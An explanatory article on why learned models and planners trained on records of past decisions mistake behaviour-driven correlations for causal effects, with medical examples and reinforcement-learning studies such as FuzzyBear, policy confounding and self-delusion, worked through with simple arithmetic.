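# When a learned model mistakes behaviour for cause: risks for medical and other high-stakes planning

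## What does it mean for a model to mistake behaviour for cause?

Machine-learning models that support medical decisions mostly learn from records of people's past decisions. A model can learn from these records which outcomes tend to follow which actions. But the records can look the same whether an action produced the outcome or the outcome followed only because of who took the action, or when. A footnote in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that could learn that leaving hospital raises the probability of being healthy.

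Hospitals send people home when they have recovered, so discharge predicts recovery well. Anyone who hears that a neighbour came home from hospital yesterday is right to expect the neighbour to be getting better. But using this link to decide how to treat patients would be useless or even harmful, because sending a patient home does not cure them.

In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 70 have recovered and 30 have not. The doctors send home 68 of the recovered patients and, by mistake, 2 of the others. Of the 70 patients who leave, 97% are healthy, compared with 7% of the 30 who stay. A model fitted to these records will forecast accurately, and it will link leaving with a large gain in health. But if the hospital sent everybody home, only 70% of those leaving would be healthy, the same share that had recovered beforehand, and the other 30 patients might well get worse without care.

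### Seeing an action and imposing it

The 97% is an observational prediction, written p(outcome | action), of what to expect when we see that someone took the action. The 70% is an interventional prediction, written p(outcome | do(action)), of what to expect when someone imposes the action regardless of the usual reasons for it. The two agree when the reasons for the action are unrelated to the outcome. Randomised trials achieve this by assigning treatments at random. In ordinary care, doctors and patients choose treatments for reasons that are usually strongly related to how the patient will fare.

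The behaviour policy is the rule or habit that produced the actions in the data, which in the ward was "discharge people once they are well". A confounder influences both the choice of action and what happens afterwards, as the patient's recovery does in the ward. A behaviour-dependent shortcut is a learned link between action and outcome that exists only because of how the people or agents in the data chose their actions.

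This mistake does little harm while the model only forecasts. A hospital manager can reasonably use the discharge link to estimate how many of last week's patients are now well. Problems start when a planner uses the model. A planner is a procedure that compares actions by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. Planners usually work with a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation, such as a patient's condition, will develop under given actions. *EHRWorld* (2026) is one example, built to simulate the course of a patient's condition from health records. The review *Medical world models* (2026) describes another, MeWM, which generates candidate treatments, simulates the state of a tumour after each, and compares the results.

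The field is young, and *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a medical world model among the 1,455 records it screened. It also describes a weakness of planning with any learned model, which is that an optimiser tends to select actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If a model badly overestimates one action in a hundred and predicts the rest well, its forecasts are still good overall, but a planner that ranks the hundred actions may put the overestimated one first.

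The discharge link would disappear if the model had all the information the doctors used. Among patients in exactly the same condition, those who happened to leave and those who happened to stay would have similar outcomes. Real models seldom have all that information. A partial model is a world model that lacks some of the information behind the actions in its training data. Rezende and colleagues state as a general rule that any information the behaviour policy uses and the model lacks acts as a confounder for that model. Models trained on hospital records are bound to be partial in this sense. A doctor who decides that a patient can go home has seen the patient walk, eat and talk, and little of that may be recorded in the database.

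### Three ways in which behaviour creates the link

An action can look better or worse than it is, depending on who ends up receiving it and at what moment.

Studies tend to overestimate the benefits of preventive care because people who use it often look after themselves in other ways too, a tendency known as health-seeking behaviour. Epidemiologists call this overestimate healthy-user bias. Siltari, Auvinen and Murtola (2021), in *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer*, review how it distorts studies of common drugs. People who take statins, which lower cholesterol, to prevent a first heart attack also tend to eat better, exercise more and attend cancer screening. They also have fewer car and workplace accidents. Statins have no plausible way of preventing car accidents, so this comparison serves as a negative control, one in which the true effect is known to be zero and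 any effect found reveals bias.

This mistake can be hard to spot because the same habit may bias estimates for different outcomes in different directions. Men who take preventive drugs also have more PSA tests, which are blood tests used to look for prostate cancer. Siltari and colleagues point out that a drug can then falsely appear to raise the risk of getting prostate cancer and, in the same men, to lower the risk of dying of it.

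A planner that treated such links as causal would call in people who never attend check-ups and credit the visits with benefits that come from the diet, exercise and caution of people who attend unprompted. The harm is seldom dramatic. Money and attention go to check-ups, while a measure that helps more ranks lower because the people who use it are less careful about their health. People have made a similar mistake without machine learning. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, an introductory guide to how researchers design studies, describes studies of influenza vaccination that compared healthy people who got vaccinated with frail or severely ill people who did not, and credited the vaccine with the difference. Those studies shaped national vaccination policy. According to the guide, more rigorous longitudinal research suggests that the vaccination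 campaigns did not lower mortality among the elderly.

Treatments for the seriously ill tend to look worse than they are, because doctors give them to patients who are already sicker or at higher risk. This is called confounding by indication. In a preliminary analysis of a Finnish cohort, Siltari's group found that men who used diuretics, drugs that drain excess fluid from the body, died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of non-users. The ratio was highest, at 3.2, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less, which would be surprising if the drugs caused the deaths. Two drugs, furosemide and spironolactone, accounted for most of the excess. Doctors prescribe both for fluid retention, a common complication of terminal cancer. When the analysis left out spironolactone and furosemide's class of diuretics, the ratio fell to 1.25. A planner working from the raw figures would steer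 patients away from diuretics, and men with advanced cancer would lose a drug that relieves their fluid retention.

Doctors' selection of patients can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, describes channelling, in which doctors steer a treatment towards or away from particular groups because of contraindications, perceived risk or earlier treatments. If surgeons decline to operate on frail patients, surgery will look safer than it would be for the frail. The direction of the error depends on how doctors select patients, which a planner cannot infer from outcomes alone.

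Discharge differs from both preventive care and treatment for the very ill because a change in the patient's health prompts the action. Rezende and colleagues note that an observational prediction captures the association between actions and rewards whether the actions caused the reward or the reward caused the actions. A similar case arises in intensive care. *Nursing intensity trajectory patterns and clinical outcomes in intensive care units*, which grouped patients by how much nursing they received over their first week, warns that intensity may fall because staff scale back care as patients recover. A planner that mistook reduced nursing for the cause of recovery would withdraw nurses to speed it up, just as it would discharge patients who still need hospital care.

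Hospitals also already want software to support discharge decisions. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* reports on a model that used 26 routinely recorded features to flag patients as ready to leave intensive care, at least five to nine hours before the doctors did and with a similar rate of adverse events. The model estimates readiness from the patient's condition, which is a sounder approach than estimating what discharge does for health. Adverse events within 72 hours were seven times as common among patients whom the doctors discharged although the model rated them not ready. Some of those events might have happened anyway, but the figure does not support the idea that leaving intensive care makes people well.

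The behaviour can also enter through the definition of the outcome. *Machine Learning for Postoperative Continuous Recovery Scores of Oncology Patients* describes recovery scores in which the discharge date was a major component, and the researchers concede that this date also depends on whether a nursing-home place is available. Two patients in the same condition could then receive different recovery profiles because one was waiting for a place.

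Worsening health can also lead people to start or stop a treatment. Men with undiagnosed prostate cancer that has spread to the bone take painkillers for the pain, so painkillers appear to cause advanced cancer. Doctors commonly stop statins and blood-pressure drugs when a cancer patient reaches the terminal phase, so stopping these drugs appears to cause death. A planner that treated this pattern as causal would keep dying patients on preventive drugs that can no longer help them.

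Epidemiologists use the term protopathic bias for cases like the painkillers, where early symptoms of a disease prompt the treatment. The scoping review *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases* distinguishes this from confounding and states that the usual statistical adjustments do not correct it. The discharge case, where recovery is a confounder, differs mostly in what the record contains. A model can adjust for the patient's condition if someone measured it before the discharge decision, but if the disease that prompted the painkillers had not yet been diagnosed, the record contains nothing to adjust for.

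### Whose behaviour?

Machine-learning research came to this problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program, or agent, tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) introduced the term policy confounding for cases where the agent's own policy creates a misleading correlation that the agent learns to rely on. For example, an agent that always takes a different route to each of two goals can learn to use its position to tell which goal is correct. This works only while the agent keeps to its routes, and fails once something pushes it off them. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes this from confounding in imitation learning, where a program learns from someone else's behaviour and plays no part in creating the misleading correlation.

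The behaviour in hospital records is mostly that of clinicians, who choose treatments, order tests and decide on discharge, and of patients, who decide whether to come in. A single entry often reflects both. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient may or may not collect it. Siltari and colleagues note that a register of purchases cannot show whether the patient took the drug.

Information that shaped a choice but is missing from the model will confound the model, whether a neural network, a surgeon or a worried parent made the choice. That information is harder to identify when people do the choosing. Rezende and colleagues can repair their models because an agent's designers fully control its decision process. They can record any quantity that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, and supply it to the world model. Nobody can do that with a doctor, though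 clinical notes and test orders give partial clues. Fan and colleagues observe that clinicians order a laboratory test because they suspect a change, so the order itself carries information about the patient. Patients leave fewer clues. The scoping review of database studies found that such databases seldom measure the healthy habits behind healthy-user bias, which makes their effect very difficult to control for.

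An artificial agent can also go back and try something else. Most medical models have to rely on offline reinforcement learning or something close to it, which means learning from stored records how to choose actions, without trying any new ones. If doctors never discharged patients in a certain state, the records contain no example of what happens when such patients are discharged.

Medical records may not stay separate from self-made data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns that clinicians respond to a model's predictions and so change the outcomes that later enter the data. If a hospital retrains its model on those data, the model learns partly from the effects of its own past predictions. This resembles the situation of the agent in the maze, except that the model affects the data through clinicians' actions.

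### Shortcuts that have nothing to do with choices

Most other shortcuts in machine learning are of a different kind. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a feature that is correlated with the answer but irrelevant to the intended task. Its medical examples include models for diagnosing pneumonia or dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another and its scanner prints a label in the corner of every X-ray, a model can score well by using the label and ignoring the lungs.

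Nobody would try to treat pneumonia by changing the label on the image, so the harm is a wrong diagnosis. The error tends to be discovered when the model's accuracy drops on images from a hospital with different labels. Engineers can then crop out the corner of the image or train the model on images from a wider mix of hospitals.

With a behaviour-dependent shortcut, the misleading feature is the action itself, which cannot be removed because a planner has to vary it. Even a complete and accurate record of every patient in the world would contain the link between discharge and recovery, since doctors everywhere discharge people who have recovered. For the same reason, a model that relies on this link will probably pass its test at the next hospital too. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains why accuracy gives so little protection here. An ordinary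 outcome model predicts what will happen if doctors keep making the same treatment decisions, but doctors consult it in order to make different ones. The paper argues that this problem is not solved by larger datasets, more flexible algorithms or prospective validation, in which researchers check the predictions against new patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm a group of patients once doctors act on it, and still separate good outcomes from bad ones as well as its makers had hoped.

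## How does the error get into a model that predicts accurately?

In a hypothetical area, a yearly check-up has no effect on anyone's health. Half the people are health-conscious. They attend with probability 0.8, and 5% of them later have a heart attack. The other half attend with probability 0.2, and 15% of them later have a heart attack. The health service records who attended and who had a heart attack, but not who was health-conscious.

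Of 1,000 people, 500 attend, and 400 of these are health-conscious. The 400 have 20 heart attacks (5%) and the other 100 attenders have 15 (15%), so the rate among all attenders is 7%. Of the 500 who stay away, only 100 are health-conscious, and the same rates give 65 heart attacks, or 13%. A model fitted to enough of these records will learn 7% and 13%, which are correct observational predictions. But if the service made everyone attend, or abolished the check-up, 100 of the 1,000 people would have a heart attack either way, so the correct interventional prediction is 10% in both cases.

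A planner that compared 7% with 13% would calculate that the check-up nearly halves the risk. It would predict that universal attendance would cut heart attacks from 100 to 70, and the service would pay for 500 extra appointments without preventing any heart attacks.

The gap of six percentage points arises entirely because health-conscious people, whose risk is ten points lower, make up 80% of attenders and 20% of non-attenders. Now suppose a publicity campaign raises attendance to 90% among the health-conscious and 70% among everyone else.

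| | People | Health-conscious | Heart attacks | Learned risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend, before the campaign | 500 | 400 | 35 | 7% |
| Stay away, before the campaign | 500 | 100 | 65 | 13% |
| Attend, after the campaign | 800 | 450 | 75 | 9.4% |
| Stay away, after the campaign | 200 | 50 | 25 | 12.5% |

A model trained on the new records would estimate the check-up's benefit at about half the old model's estimate, although nobody's risk has changed. The old model also no longer predicts accurately. It predicts 82 heart attacks under the new pattern of attendance, but there are still 100.

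Risk scores for patients can shift in the same way. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) compared two versions of a standard model, each trained on data generated under a different treatment policy. The two versions ranked patients by severity in slightly different orders (rank correlation 0.857, where 1 means identical order). The paper attributes this to the model's implicit dependence on the treatment policy in its training data.

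### The behaviour policy inside the prediction

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, write the probability of a whole record as a product with one factor for each variable, given its causes. For the check-up the product is

p(type of person) × p(attends | type) × p(heart attack | type, attends).

The middle factor is the behaviour policy. Making everyone attend removes that factor, because a person's type no longer affects whether they attend. An ordinary model is fitted to records in which type did affect attendance, so its predictions depend on the behaviour policy.

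Rezende and colleagues show what this does to a planner in a toy problem called FuzzyBear. An agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. Hugging the teddy earns a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns nothing. The agent sees which bear it has met before it acts. Its model of rewards is partial, and receives only the list of actions, such as "visit forest, hug". Writing π(hug | bear) for the probability that the agent hugged a given bear in the past, the model learns

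value of hugging = Σ p(bear | hug) × reward(bear, hug),

where p(bear | hug) = p(bear) × π(hug | bear) / Σ p(bear′) × π(hug | bear′).

Each sum runs over the two bears. The behaviour policy enters in the second line, which is Bayes' rule. The interventional prediction is the first line with p(bear) in place of p(bear | hug).

Suppose the agent has hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. Then 90% of the hugs on record involved a teddy, and the model estimates the value of hugging as 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. The actual value of hugging every bear it meets is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

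The error leads to a bad decision in a second version of the problem, where the agent can stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. A planner using the model compares 0.85 with 0.6 and enters the forest. If it then hugs the bear as planned, it earns 0.25 on average. Even an agent that looked at the bear first and always chose correctly would average only 0.5, so staying at home is best. Rezende and colleagues also describe a version of the model that avoids this mistake.

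The overestimate grows with the skill of the agent that produced the data. If the agent had hugged at random, the model would have learned the correct value of 0.25. If the agent hugged the right bear and avoided the wrong one about 73% of the time, the learned value would reach 0.6 and the forest would start to look better than home. With perfect behaviour, the learned value would be 1. If the agent mostly hugged grizzlies, the model would underestimate the value of hugging. Similarly, a model without access to surgeons' reasons for operating will overrate the operation for other patients, and the error will grow as surgeons get better at choosing patients who will benefit.

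The error can grow with longer plans. Rezende and colleagues derive a formula for sequences of actions in which each further action shifts the model's implicit estimate of the hidden situation. Suppose that people in the check-up example decide afresh each year, with the same probabilities, and that the records cover several years. People who attend two years in a row have a heart attack rate of 5.6%, those who attend three in a row 5.2%, and those who miss three in a row 14.8%. A planner using this model would therefore rate three check-ups above one, even though the check-ups are useless.

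A model that leaves out the action still reflects the behaviour policy. Many risk scores predict an outcome from a patient's characteristics alone, and so average over whatever treatment such patients usually received. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that such a model underestimates the untreated risk of cases that responded well to treatment in the past. If a hypothetical infection kills 40% of untreated patients and 5% of treated ones, and doctors treat 90% of cases, the recorded death rate is 8.5%. The score would rank these patients below others with an untreatable condition that kills 10%, and a hospital that used the score to decide whom to treat first would get the order wrong.

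*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) argues that treating decision support as a pure prediction problem has limitations as serious as those of causal models, which rely on assumptions that may be false, such as the absence of unmeasured confounders. The infection example supports this, since the ranking is useful only if doctors keep treating 90% of cases.

### Why more data and better forecasts do not help

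The 7% and 13% in the check-up example are the exact rates among people who attend and people who do not, so the error does not come from sampling. More records from the same population would give the same rates.

Training also favours these figures over the ones a planner needs. A forecast's error here is its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 for a heart attack and 0 for none. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk, which is the right answer for planning, has an average error of 0.0900. The model that gives 7% and 13% has an average error of 0.0891. Any procedure that minimises prediction error will therefore select the second model, and tests on new patients from the same population will also favour it.

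A better analysis of the same two columns would not solve the problem. Consider a second imaginary population in which everybody is equally careful, half of them attend by chance, and the check-up itself lowers the risk of a heart attack from 13% to 7%. Its records of attendance and heart attacks would look just like those of the first population, but universal attendance would prevent 30 heart attacks per 1,000 people in the second population and none in the first. Rezende and colleagues give the general result that, without further assumptions, neither more data nor a more flexible model can recover the interventional prediction.

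Statistics cannot always show even the direction of cause and effect. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, the season affects how long a lawn sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both affect how slippery the pavement is. A diagram with the arrows reversed, so that slippery pavement causes rain, implies the same statistical independences.

Another million rows of data would not help the health service, but a new column recording who is health-conscious would help a great deal if the model used it.

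### When the record is complete but the model drops part of it

A model can also go wrong even when the record contains all the relevant information. Suppose doctors at a hospital treat a certain infection with penicillin unless the patient is allergic to it, and give allergic patients a more expensive drug. Both drugs work, and the record lists every patient's allergies. The allergy column doesn't improve a model's predictions of recovery, because everyone who received penicillin could tolerate it. A model that ignores the column will remain accurate as long as the doctors keep checking for allergies. But a planner using this model to find the cheapest effective drug would choose penicillin for everyone, including allergic patients, whom it could kill.

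This invented case is an example of policy confounding, which Suau and colleagues define using a two-goal maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then walks to the far end of the maze, where it receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other. Each step also gives a reward of −0.1. The agent can always see where it is, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember the colour.

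The definition depends on the agent's representation, which is the set of variables it selects from everything it has observed. A representation is Markov if its variables are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, whatever the agent does. It is minimal if removing any one variable would make it no longer Markov. In the maze, the minimal representation consists of the signal and the current location.

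Suau and colleagues then define a weaker, policy-specific version, which requires the variables to be sufficient only in the states that the agent's policy visits and only for the actions it takes there. Once the agent has settled into a separate route for each signal, its location shows from the first step which signal it saw. The policy-specific minimal representation is then the location alone, and the agent can forget the signal without losing any reward.

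Under this policy, an agent at the green goal always earns 1. If someone placed an agent there regardless of the signal, it might earn 1 or lose 1. Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded by the policy when observing its variables at certain values leads to different predictions than setting them to those values. They prove that whenever an agent following a policy needs only some of the variables in the minimal representation, the reduced representation is confounded.

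The agent may also come to rely on a variable that has nothing to do with the task. In another of their examples, an agent always starts from the same square and follows the same route to its goal, so it can predict everything from the number of steps it has taken and ignore where it is.

Neural networks are vulnerable to this problem because they can learn to ignore an input and so treat different states as the same. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state cannot do this. The risk is greatest late in training, when the agent has committed to one policy and repeatedly sees the same few routes. It may then lose information that mattered while it was exploring. Data from many different policies weaken the misleading link, so a hospital whose doctors all follow one strict protocol would be a poor source of training data, even if its records were thorough. Suau and colleagues demonstrate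 the problem in small teaching examples and leave open how far it occurs in more realistic settings.

### When a model takes its own action as evidence

Some systems imitate experts instead of using a planner to compare outcomes. They take whatever action their model predicts an expert would take next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that such a system can treat its own action as evidence about the world, an error they call self-delusion.

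Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts a prize with probability 1.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 2. If it processes this choice as it would an expert's, it reasons that people open box 2 only when the prize is there, and again predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have been just as certain about box 1. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which leaves the chance that the prize is in box 2 where it was:

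p(prize | do(open box 2)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

In a longer task, this mistake can outweigh evidence that the model is wrong. Ortega and colleagues describe a row of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the imitating model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds therefore double, and the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one of the paper's sample runs, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds although machine 1 was the best.

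A clinical model could make the same mistake while writing a treatment plan. If it included an antibiotic more or less by chance, it might then predict laboratory results typical of a bacterial infection, because doctors in its training data prescribed antibiotics to patients with such infections.

Ortega and colleagues describe self-delusion as unrelated to what they call observational confounding. The work they cite on confounding includes invariant risk minimisation, a method for training models to ignore correlations that hold in some environments but not others. They also credit Rezende's group with making related points, and the arithmetic supports this connection, since the hidden position of the prize, like the hidden bear, influences both the recorded action and the outcome. In self-delusion, the model also treats its own actions as evidence, so an early guess can distort every later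 step. More data from the expert would not prevent this. Ortega and colleagues say the bias would remain even if the records contained every possible sequence of events.

### When a good action looks bad

So far the hidden information has been about the state of the world when someone acted. It can also be about what the decision-maker will do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem predictor-policy incoherence and illustrates it with a card game.

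A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability ½, and all other sequences lose. The best strategy is therefore to play three diamonds. But suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond play two more, so they win a quarter of the time, while those who start with a heart win half the time. Among the winners, one third started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart.

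A common way to turn such a model into an agent is to tell it that the game ends in a win and ask which card comes next. This agent will start with a heart two times out of three. But if it started with a diamond, it would play the other two cards correctly, because every winner who started with a diamond did. The agent avoids a good opening because most of the players who used it in the training data went on to make mistakes that the agent would not make.

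Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games removes the problem in the limit. In the card game, the probability of opening with a diamond would rise from ⅓ to ½, then ⅔, then ⅘, because the later rounds no longer contain random mistakes.

Medical records could produce the same pattern. If an operation works well only with careful aftercare, and most hospitals in the data provided poor aftercare, the operation will look bad. A planner that evaluated the operation separately from the aftercare would reject it, even at a hospital that could provide excellent aftercare.

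### When the two predictions agree

For a single decision, the observational and interventional predictions agree within each situation if the model includes all the reasons for the action that also affect the outcome, and if people have tried each action in each situation. Averaging over situations then gives

p(outcome | do(action)) = Σ p(situation) × p(outcome | situation, action).

If the health service had recorded who was health-conscious, a model could have found a risk of 5% in one group and 15% in the other, whether or not people attended. Applying the backdoor adjustment formula, which here weights the two groups equally, gives the correct 10%.

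A record of the reasons is not enough in the penicillin example, because no allergic patient ever received penicillin and the formula would need to know what happened to those who did. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* suggests filtering out cases in which the decision was nearly certain. This avoids unsupported predictions, but it leaves the planner with no prediction for the patients whose doctors had no doubt about what to do.

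Researchers can check from the records whether people tried each action in each recorded situation, at least when there are few situations and many patients. Checking that the records include every reason for people's choices is much harder. The two imaginary populations had identical records but differed in whether a reason was missing, so telling them apart would take outside knowledge, such as a survey of people's habits.

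Randomising the action removes the need to know the reasons for it. If the agent in FuzzyBear hugs every kind of bear with the same probability, that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and p(bear | hug) becomes p(bear). Rezende and colleagues warn that this does not scale well, because an agent that ignores its situation when it acts needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states. In medicine, doctors also cannot ethically treat seriously ill patients at random, except where they are unsure which treatment is better.

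*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) lists the narrow conditions under which even a randomised trial supports decisions directly. The trial has to take place in the population where the model will be used and compare the same treatment strategies that the model will compare. Participants must also keep to their assigned treatment and stay in the study to the end. Suppose the health service sent out check-up invitations at random and let people decide whether to come. Comparing the invited with the uninvited would correctly show equal rates of heart attack. But if people attended with the original probabilities, a model that compared invited people who came with invited people who didn't would again learn 7% and 13%.

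An uncorrected partial model also gives the right answer in two other cases. The first is a fully deterministic environment, where the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so no chance event can influence both a later action and the outcome, but few patients are that predictable. The second is when the planner keeps to the policy that produced the data. Its forecasts are then correct, but it has nothing new to recommend. The error can also be small enough to ignore. Ortega and colleagues expect little self-delusion when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden state, as when a patient's symptoms and test results leave no real doubt about the diagnosis.

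When treatment extends over several decisions, the effect of one decision depends on those that follow it, and randomisation does not remove that dependence. The players in the card game chose every card at random, so nothing hidden influenced their first choice, but the model still undervalued the diamond. Its figure of one quarter was the correct interventional prediction for a diamond followed by random play. Similarly, a trial that randomised an operation at hospitals with poor aftercare would correctly estimate the effect of the operation followed by poor aftercare. To use that estimate elsewhere, a planner would need to know what care followed the operation in the trial and what care would follow it now.

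## Do artificial agents make this error in controlled experiments?

Researchers have repeatedly produced the error in simulated environments, where they know the true effect of every action and can compare it with a model's prediction. In 2020, Rezende and colleagues tested planners on a 3D maze, a small version of Pac-Man and the two bear problems.

FuzzyBear has so few states that the researchers could calculate exactly what a model would learn from unlimited data. They drew 500 behaviour policies at random, worked out the model each would produce, and calculated how much reward the best plan would earn according to that model. The calculation assumes that every model fits its data perfectly, so poor training cannot explain the results.

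The uncorrected model became more over-optimistic as the behaviour policy improved, consistent with the earlier arithmetic. When the behaviour policy was bad, the model was too pessimistic to be useful. For example, a planner using the records of an agent that had hugged only grizzlies would run from every bear and earn nothing. A corrected model, which also uses the action the agent intended before any random exploration, always gave estimates between what the behaviour policy had earned and what a planner could achieve.

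The group then trained neural networks on AvoidFuzzyBear, the version in which the agent can stay at home. An agent collected data by visiting the forest half the time and responding correctly to the bear 90% of the time. A new policy then learned only from experience simulated by the model. Across 50 runs, the uncorrected model predicted a reward above 0.6, but the policy received less than the 0.6 available from staying at home. With the corrected model, the predicted and actual rewards were both 0.6.

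### Searching further ahead

Many planners use tree search, working through possible sequences of actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. On AvoidFuzzyBear, an exhaustive tree search went wrong once it looked three levels ahead, which covered the choice of the forest, the chance meeting with a bear and the response. A shallower search never reaches the hug, the action that the model overrates.

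MuZero, a planning system from DeepMind that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, uses a partial model of the kind that should fail here. Rezende and colleagues found that it did surprisingly well, and they traced this to four features:

- MuZero estimates the value of going to the forest before it considers what to do there. This estimate is correct, because the agent makes that choice before it meets a bear, and it discourages the search from going further into the forest.
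- The search favours actions that MuZero's learned policy rates as likely. This helps when the action leading to the overrated branch is not the most likely one, and MuZero had less trouble when fewer than half the bears were teddies.
- MuZero averages the estimates from all the positions it has searched, so the correct early estimate loses its influence only after many simulations.
- In a version with separate branches for chance events, the search spreads out more and stays shallower, so it relies more on the correct early estimate.

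None of these features corrects the model. The third also suggests that giving such a planner more computing time could make its decisions worse.

In the Pac-Man game, where ghosts move partly at random, every model learned from games played by the same pretrained agent, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. Under both kinds of search, planners earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one. With the corrected model, the MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the one that had produced the data.

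In the 3D maze, food appears at random on the left or the right. A trained agent walks to the side where the food is, so its records link each turn with finding food. The researchers gave each model three frames that did not reveal the food's location and a fixed series of actions, then had it generate the images that would follow. The uncorrected model generated food too often, while the corrected model generated it about half the time, which matches the maze.

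### Agents that stop checking

The agents that Suau and colleagues studied made a different mistake. They dropped information they would later need. In the Frozen T-Maze, the researchers trained agents in the maze with the green or purple signal, then tested them in a copy with ice in the middle. The ice makes an agent slide between the upper and lower paths, but only to places it could have reached in the original maze.

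Averaged over 10 trials, the agents' rewards in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agents settled into fixed routes. Their rewards in the ordinary maze showed no such fall. Once their routes were fixed, the agents were relying on their position instead of the signal, and sliding on the ice broke the link between the two. An agent partway through training could therefore cope with the ice better than a fully trained one.

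Two other environments gave similar results. In Key2Door, an agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training it always starts near the key, so whenever it is near the door it already has the key. When the researchers started it near the door, it acted as if it had the key. In Diversion, the agent can see everything it needs, including its row, but its usual route never enters the bottom row. It learned to ignore its row and failed when a diversion sent it into the bottom row.

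The same kind of habit can mislead a world model about cause and effect. In a hypothetical grid world, food restores an agent's health and keys only open chests. If the agent's usual route takes it past a key just before each meal, a partial model that does not represent food could learn that picking up keys restores health. Its forecasts would be accurate as long as the agent kept to that route. But a planner using the model to help a weak agent might send it to collect keys instead of food, and the agent could starve.

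Suau and colleagues also varied how much of its past each agent learned from. Agents trained with PPO, which uses only recent experience from the current policy, failed in all three test environments. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of older experience, handled the ice well when the store held the last 100,000 steps. They did worse when it held only 10,000, because it soon contained little except the same few routes.

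Random actions helped in some cases. DQN agents with the small store could still cope with the ice if they kept choosing 10% of their actions at random. PPO agents also avoided the decline in the icy maze when the researchers replaced 20% of their actions with random ones. In Key2Door, however, random noise was not enough, presumably because a few random steps seldom leave an agent near the door without a key. The maze and the task stayed the same, but the error appeared or disappeared depending on how varied the data were, which is good evidence that repetitive behaviour causes it.

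### How much a rare failure counts

A 2025 follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, finds that how an agent scores its actions also matters. A simple method strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. Many algorithms instead use the advantage, which is that reward minus the average reward in situations the agent treats as the same.

Suppose an agent in Key2Door tracks only its location. In 100 visits to a spot near the door, it has the key 95 times and earns a reward of 1 by moving right. The other 5 times it has no key and earns nothing. If it learns from the rewards themselves, each of the 95 successes strengthens its tendency to move right, and the 5 failures have no effect. If it learns from the advantage, it first subtracts the average reward, 0.95. Each success then counts for 0.05 and each failure for −0.95, so one failure counts as much as 19 successes. Over the 100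 visits the two effects cancel out, unless the agent starts to track whether it has the key.

The paper proves a general version of this:

advantage = (1 − p) × (Q − Q̃).

Here p is the probability of this state and action, given what the agent keeps track of. Q is the expected return from that state and action, and Q̃ is the average return from the alternatives the agent groups with them. More routine cases have smaller weights.

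With unlimited data, both methods would change the policy the same way on average. The difference matters because agents learn from small batches, in which every example may come from the usual route. In three simple environments, agents that learned from the unadjusted values failed away from their usual routes, but agents that learned from advantages did not. Advantages cannot be complete protection, though, because PPO ordinarily uses them and it failed in the earlier mazes. *Breaking Habits* also reports that batch size and rescaling advantages can significantly affect what an agent learns to ignore.

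### Does the prediction change when the action changes?

Two papers from October 2026 look for a more basic failure, in which a world model's predictions depend too little on the action it is given. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Experts who are far from the block almost always move towards it, so a model trained on their behaviour could predict a next image showing that move, whatever action it is given. The paper proves that if the expert's action depends only on the state, a model that does not use the action at all can have zero error on the expert's data.

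Their action-sensitivity test works as follows:

1. Take a state from the training data and the action that the expert took there.
2. Give both to the model and record its internal representation, the set of numbers from which it makes its prediction.
3. Keep the state the same and replace the action with each of a fixed set of alternatives. For Push-T there are nine, including no movement, all within the range of actions in the training data.
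4. Measure how far each replacement shifts the representation, and average these distances.
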